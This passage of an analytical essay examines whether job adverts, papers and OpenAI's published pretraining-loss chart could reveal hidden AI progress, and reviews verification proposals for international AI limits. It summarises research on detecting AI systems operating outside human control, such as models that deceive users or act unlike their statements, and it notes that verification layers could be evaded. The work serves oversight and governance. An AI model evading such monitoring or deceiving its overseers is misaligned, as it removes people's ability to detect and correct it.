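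DeepSeek reportedly wanted those chips to run its models, which fits Wu and colleagues' guess about how Chinese laboratories use domestic chips. This doesn't show how much those laboratories still depend on Nvidia for training.

| Inference | Field | Method | Purpose | Scale | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Hutcheson, March: OpenAI is developing its own chips | Public | No claim | Public | No claim | No claim |
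| Denain and Hutcheson, March: OpenAI's device is portable, with a camera and its own AI chip | Public | Not settled | Public | No claim | Not settled |
| Denain and Hutcheson, March: Anthropic is not developing chips | Probably right in March, wrong by August | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Wu and colleagues, June: DeepSeek is preparing a data centre in Inner Mongolia | Probably right | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim |
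| Wu and colleagues, June: Chinese laboratories depend on Nvidia but often run models on domestic chips | Public | Partly supported | No claim | Not settled | No claim |
| SiliconANGLE, August: Claude will help to test Anthropic's chip, which is for running models | Public | Probably right | Partly right | No claim | No claim |

Most of the "public" entries are there because these companies like to talk about their plans. The advertisements mainly added technical details to projects people already knew about. The DeepSeek opening is the most likely to have revealed something new, though its readers may only have seen a public notice before the newspapers reported it.

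### What a list of vacancies leaves out

The number of openings in the table is weak evidence of how many people work on a project. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none. With 15 openings for a device, OpenAI could have had 15 people working on it or several hundred.

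The list can also change quickly. Wu and colleagues, whose charts show openings on 23 June, counted 47 postings at DeepSeek. *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (Xu, 2026) reports that on 25 June the company announced that it wanted to at least double every department, and advertised 33 kinds of job. Data collected a few days later could have given a rather different picture of the company.

In September DeepSeek advertised about 150 more positions, all in engineering and none in research. Analysts told Tao that this reflected an industry moving from training models to building the systems around them. That may be right, but DeepSeek may also have recruited for research first, since its June drive had included jobs in deep-learning research and pretraining data. The September jobs also required two to ten years of experience, while Wu and colleagues had found that Chinese laboratories asked for an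 average of only 1.6 years.

Instead of advertising their most important jobs, companies can approach the few people who have done the work before, as Huawei's recruiters did with ASML's engineers. In August 2026 Anthropic hired Salek, a Google chip veteran, for its compute team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). A hire like this can reveal more than an advertisement because outsiders can look up what the person has built. But it is better evidence of a company's goals than of its methods, as Noam Brown's move to OpenAI showed. Departures are harder to interpret, since people also leave over money, quarrels or boredom.

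The research jobs that companies do advertise often have very general titles. Anthropic's April list includes research engineers for "Discovery", "Universes", "Tokens" and "Science of Scaling". The full advertisements contain more detail. Denain and Hutcheson learned from one that the Universes team was building realistic settings in which models practise long tasks. But many laboratories were doing this kind of training, and the advertisement did not reveal what Anthropic had discovered or what it would try next.

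The same list is much more precise about sales and property. It advertises for someone to sell to federal transport agencies and for a lawyer to handle data-centre construction. A company needs to tell salespeople who the customers are before they apply, but can wait until researchers have signed a contract to tell them about a secret project. Advertisements are therefore likely to be most detailed about the parts of a company that competitors could already see.

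### Nuclear experts at AI companies

Some of the most alarming advertisements of 2026 came from safety teams. Anthropic's April list included a policy manager for "Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives" and an investigator of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the company was also looking for an "Enforcement Analyst focused on Radiological & Nuclear Harms". Anthropic wanted people who understood these fields and could think like an attacker, so that they could stop Claude from helping anyone build a weapon.

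In October DeepMind advertised for physicists and nuclear engineers. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* that applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of working with an American government laboratory, and familiarity with policy in areas such as arms control or the care of nuclear stockpiles. DeepMind preferred people who had also worked at major laser facilities. It offered $174,000 to $252,000 a year, plus a bonus.

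DeepMind advertised for people to test whether AI models could help someone design a nuclear bomb. The recruits would join a team within its "Responsible Development and Innovation" group and examine how much help models gave with fission, fusion and the physics of thermonuclear weapons. Someone who read only the qualifications might think DeepMind was designing a bomb itself.

The two purposes require many of the same skills. A tester has to know what useful advice about a bomb looks like to judge whether a model has given it. The same dual-use problem made Soviet biology papers hard to interpret. It would be especially troublesome if the suspected project were an AI model for weapons designers, because that would also need physicists to write questions and mark answers.

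The advertisements contain some evidence against that suspicion. DeepMind wanted its experts to work in a "demonstrably unclassified" way, for example by testing models on related science that also has civilian uses. A project to design real weapons for a government would probably need people with access to classified information. A company with something to hide would also have good reason not to put "nuclear" in a public job description.

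A stated safety purpose isn't proof, though, as Biopreparat's defensive cover story showed. A company with a secret weapons project might also keep an ordinary safety team that would recruit the same experts. If companies with and without such a project are equally likely to place the advertisement, the advertisement isn't evidence either way.

The sales section of Anthropic's April job list includes an account executive for "DOD/IC", meaning the Defense Department and the intelligence community, and a technical adviser for national security customers. Someone who searched the list for "weapons" to learn about Anthropic's military and intelligence customers would find the safety job but miss both of these.

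## Could these methods reveal a risky AI project?

DeepMind and Anthropic advertised for nuclear experts to do safety work, but the advertisements were unusual enough to notice. A government watching for dangerous AI development would usually have less evidence. It might suspect that a company or state is training a far more capable model than it admits, or letting AI systems improve their successors with little human supervision. Either project would use much the same people, chips and code as ordinary AI research.

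In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining progress, which showed a sharp acceleration early in the year. Researchers can use it to check whether anyone outside the company had noticed.

### What AI laboratories still make public

Some companies still explain how they train their models. DeepSeek does, and in June 2026 Microsoft AI published a technical report on its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, with charts of its test scores rising during reinforcement learning (Microsoft AI, 2026). The company's researchers also explained that they had avoided distillation, although it is faster, because they thought a model that imitates another is harder to steer.

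The leading American laboratories are more guarded. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made it harder to get approval to publish. These restrictions make a gap in publication weaker evidence of hidden work. If DeepMind's researchers stop publishing on a topic, the embargo alone could explain a gap of up to six months, and a longer gap may only mean that an internal reviewer refused permission.

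Counting patents is unlikely to fill the gap. A patent on a training method is hard to enforce, because the patent holder can seldom tell from a rival's finished model how it was trained, so a laboratory has good reason to keep the method secret. American patent applications also normally become public only after 18 months, so one filed in February 2026, when OpenAI's acceleration began, would appear in August 2027.

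Companies also publish figures about themselves, but they choose which ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much its staff use AI agents, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that laboratories rarely share figures on pretraining.

Laboratories can also keep whole models to themselves. A chart of OpenAI's pretraining record includes an unreleased model, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted was ahead of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest public model. Outsiders could not have measured that lead without the chart.

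### What OpenAI's pretraining record showed

The record uses *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in a text gives

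$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, its loss on them would be (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. A lower loss means better predictions.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. A Chinese news summary, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At a loss of about 0.76, models began solving mathematical problems that had been open for years. Across these three losses, the typical (geometric average) probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

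METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, then fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model, and found that the decline sped up in February 2026 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

A small correction to the earlier rate would change the factor of seven a lot, because that rate is so close to zero. Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The slow early line therefore averages one large step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with a long stretch of almost no progress.

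Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so without a correction the chart could understate progress after GPT-4 and make the later acceleration look sharper than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted that, but OpenAI admitted that the sample of code was small.

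### Had anyone outside noticed?

Nobody appears to have predicted the acceleration from OpenAI's papers or hiring. Few of the jobs OpenAI was advertising in early March 2026 were in research. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who had helped count those openings for Epoch AI, learned about the acceleration when everyone else did and then helped METR measure it.

Test scores were a more promising public source, but they did not track OpenAI's progress in pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the ECI, its index of many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining was barely improving. Epoch AI linked the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which come after pretraining.

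According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss broke from its trend that year, but the ECI and another capability index did not. METR's researchers suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Anyone who had used the ECI to track OpenAI's pretraining would have seen an acceleration in 2024 that wasn't there and missed the one in 2026.

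METR had also studied other public evidence. Its *Notes* (2026) include an April study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and an August study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of the rate of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security. Such records can show whether AI is speeding up research in general, but they are less useful for finding out which laboratory has improved its pretraining.

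Insiders gave better clues. In December 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told colleagues about a new model, code-named Garlic, that did well against Google's and Anthropic's best models on coding and reasoning. Around March 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described another model, Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, used that remark to argue that the acceleration was largely explicable from public information. OpenAI was widely known to have struggled with pretraining for two years. If it then fixed the problem, it could have applied two years of ordinary improvements together and trained several larger models in quick succession. gw called this the explanation to beat and criticised METR for leaving it out.

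The explanation is plausible, but gw offered it after seeing the chart. In March, readers who believed Brockman had reason to expect a better model. They would have found it much harder to infer how much better, since executives praise their next model whether it is a slight improvement or a breakthrough.

Of the five points, the field and purpose were already public, outsiders seem to have missed the scale and timing, and the method is still unsettled. Raschka wanted to see the same losses plotted against the computation used in training, which would help to separate better methods from bigger training runs. The chart also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI systems. According to 杨, Pachocki wrote that AI had begun contributing ideas for pretraining algorithms and that an avalanche of advances might follow as early as 2027. Progress driven by AI is more worrying than a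 company catching up on delayed work, but both could produce the same curve.

Outsiders also disagreed about why Anthropic's models had started improving faster. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that public benchmark scores showed the models improving about twice as fast from late 2025. Others credited AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist asked whether the cause was just the boost from reasoning training that OpenAI had enjoyed a year earlier.

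Even with an accurate loss figure, a government would not have known which dangers to prepare for. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### What verification proposals use instead of papers

Researchers who want international limits on AI have mostly looked for evidence that a laboratory can't withhold so easily. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how countries could check that nobody was secretly carrying out a large training run. They preferred tracking AI chips to searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could record the chips as they leave the factory, count them in their data centres and install cameras to check that they stay there.

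Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. One approach is *compute accounting*, in which a data centre keeps a log of its work and inspectors check samples, for example by rerunning some of the work on computers that both sides trust. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 7.1 million, the remaining 100,000 are far too few for a forbidden training run that would need, say, 5 million.

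Scher and Thiergart also recommended whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which can test almost any claim about a laboratory. Their summary of the main methods does not include scientific publications.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The paper lists open-source information only as one of several "less robust" supplements, alongside satellite images.

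Each of the six layers is supposed to be able to catch a violation by itself. If each had a 30% chance of missing one, and their failures were independent, all six would miss it only 0.07% of the time. But whistleblowing, interviews and some intelligence work all depend on staff being willing to talk. If these three layers always failed together, the figure would be 0.8%, about eleven times as high. That is still low, but it depends on technical layers that mostly do not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get around them until substantial further research is done.

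Their proposal also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) addresses the harder problem of finding forbidden research, which may need far fewer chips. It lists 28 possible mechanisms: eight for covert projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five for monitored chips and three for stopping dangerous knowledge and models from spreading.

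Whistleblowers come first on the list of ways to detect covert projects. Scher's model for rewarding them is an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspections have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets member states demand a search of any site in another member state at short notice, though none has ever done so.

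Scher gives publications two roles. First, people who openly continue forbidden research, perhaps because they object to the ban, might post their results online. Analysts could find these results much as the International Atomic Energy Agency finds undeclared experiments in scientific papers. Second, declared laboratories would submit their research to inspectors before publishing it. Neither would do much to reveal a secret project. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably work best for that.

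Another of the 28 mechanisms resembles the test that OpenAI's record made possible. Inspectors would look for models that had become more capable than their declared training could explain. They would need access to the models. Scher warns that nobody can yet predict accurately how much a given amount of training should improve a model, so a surprising result would justify only further investigation.

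Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, relied most on open sources, but they were looking for an AI system operating outside human control, not a laboratory's research agenda. After interviewing 14 specialists, they identified 12 kinds of trace. One is publicly shared conversations in which a model appears to deceive or manipulate the user. Another is a mismatch between ability and purpose, such as highly sophisticated methods applied to a trivial task. None of the 12 is a scientific paper. Public code and procurement records are the closest to the traces that other analysts have used to study laboratories.

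Bollinger and colleagues thought the most reliable place to look was the traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. But those companies can see far more of this traffic than outsiders can, so it is an awkward example of open-source intelligence. The researchers therefore call open sources "complementary, not primary" and doubt that these sources could reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The methods are also untested because nobody has confirmed a case to test them on.

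| Proposal | What it is meant to find | Role of published research | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Large forbidden training runs | None among the main methods | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers, interviews |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Violations that use thousands of chips | A supplement, as part of open-source information | Three technical layers and three that depend on people |
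| Scher, 2026 | Forbidden research of any size | Exposes people who break the rules openly | Whistleblowers, intelligence, automated checks of code and chip use |
| Bollinger and colleagues, 2026 | AI systems outside human control | None | Shared conversations, network traffic, comparing a model's statements with its actions |

### How much would forbidden research need?

Scher summarises a study in which Peter Barnett estimated how much computing capacity researchers had needed to develop the new methods in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the methods needed less than the equivalent of eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Scher knows of no way to find every computer cluster of that size. Chip tracking could therefore reliably detect large training runs but still miss much of the research that makes those runs more effective.

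The optimistic reply is that an idea has to work in a large model before it matters much, and many ideas that look good in small experiments fail at larger scale. Scher cites research finding that the benefits of several of the most important advances vary with scale. Testing those advances properly takes more chips, and a larger number of chips is easier to notice. But people who study the question disagree about how much a shortage of chips limits AI research.

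Barnett's figure also covers the computing power needed to develop each method, but excludes failed ideas. A laboratory that tries twenty ideas for every one that works needs many more experiments than the successful idea alone required.

Detection is easier because few researchers have the skills to work on such a project. Scher puts the group worth watching at perhaps tens of thousands of people, though estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. A larger group means more false positives. A method that wrongly flagged 1% of people would pick out 300 innocent researchers in a group of 30,000, which investigators could manage, but 100,000 in a group of 10 million.

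A ban would also reduce the number of people involved, since most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

All this assumes that people do the research. If AI systems take over the work, a secret project would need few recruits, leaving fewer people who might resign, talk to a journalist or report it. Papers, job advertisements and staff moves would reveal even less than they do now, because few human scientists would be wanting credit for their work. Scher sees one advantage, that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people. But inspectors would still need to know where the systems were running, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem of all.

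### The cost of a false alarm

A warning system that runs continuously will produce false alarms. If analysts check 20 laboratories with nothing to hide, and do so every three months with a method that wrongly flags each one 5% of the time, they will average four false alarms a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of a year without any is under 2%.

The danger of a false alarm is that a rival state or company will believe it and speed up its own work. General Keegan's mistaken claim about a Soviet beam weapon helped to expand American research on such weapons. A government that misread a rival's progress in AI could also attack a project that posed no threat. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a future in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. This arrangement would be stable only if the countries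 could see one another's work clearly, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under it as high.

One reply is that the right response depends on how costly a mistake would be. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting against a real project, $C$ the cost of acting against an innocent laboratory, and $p$ the probability that the alarm is correct. Acting is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If $B$ is 20 and the harm from a mistaken private enquiry is 1, the enquiry is worthwhile whenever $p$ is above about 5%. If the harm from a mistaken public accusation is 30, the accusation is worthwhile only when $p$ is above 60%. An alarm with a 14% chance of being right, like those in the screening example at the start, would justify the enquiry but not the accusation.

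The calculation helps only if the accused laboratory can answer the enquiry convincingly. A list of publications cannot prove that a laboratory has no secret project, but an inspection of its chips might come close. Better verification could therefore calm a race by clearing innocent laboratories as well as catching guilty ones. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, to guard against hasty reactions.

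Accurate information can also alarm rivals. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's losses would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had improved to an agreed level. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in reply.

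The response was encouraging, but the circumstances were favourable because OpenAI had volunteered the figures and nobody was accusing anyone. Kaplan also thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a laboratory could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

### Would laboratories publish less?

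A laboratory that expects suspicious readers has a reason to publish less. Its lawyers might hold back a harmless paper because an outsider could misinterpret it. The public would then lose useful research, including work on safety, and analysts would have less evidence to work with.

AI companies probably already hide their most valuable research from competitors, so a few government analysts would do little to increase secrecy about it. But that also means the analysts would learn little from what companies still disclose. Any additional secrecy would most likely affect papers that companies can share without losing much, which are also the papers that other researchers can still use.

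Scher's catalogue includes more direct restrictions on publication. Inspectors would review sensitive papers before release, and laboratories would protect their algorithms to keep other groups from copying them. Scher notes that computer scientists often work in public code repositories and would have to stop doing so for sensitive research. The rules might slow dangerous work, but they would also make a missing paper even weaker evidence of a secret project, because the laboratory could be withholding it to comply with the law.

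Watching people more closely carries other risks. The 28 mechanisms include monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and Baker and colleagues add that verification could expose trade secrets and concentrate power. Both papers propose safeguards. For instance, software could check a laboratory's code and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not have to read all of it. Whistleblower programmes intrude less, since most employees never have to deal with them.
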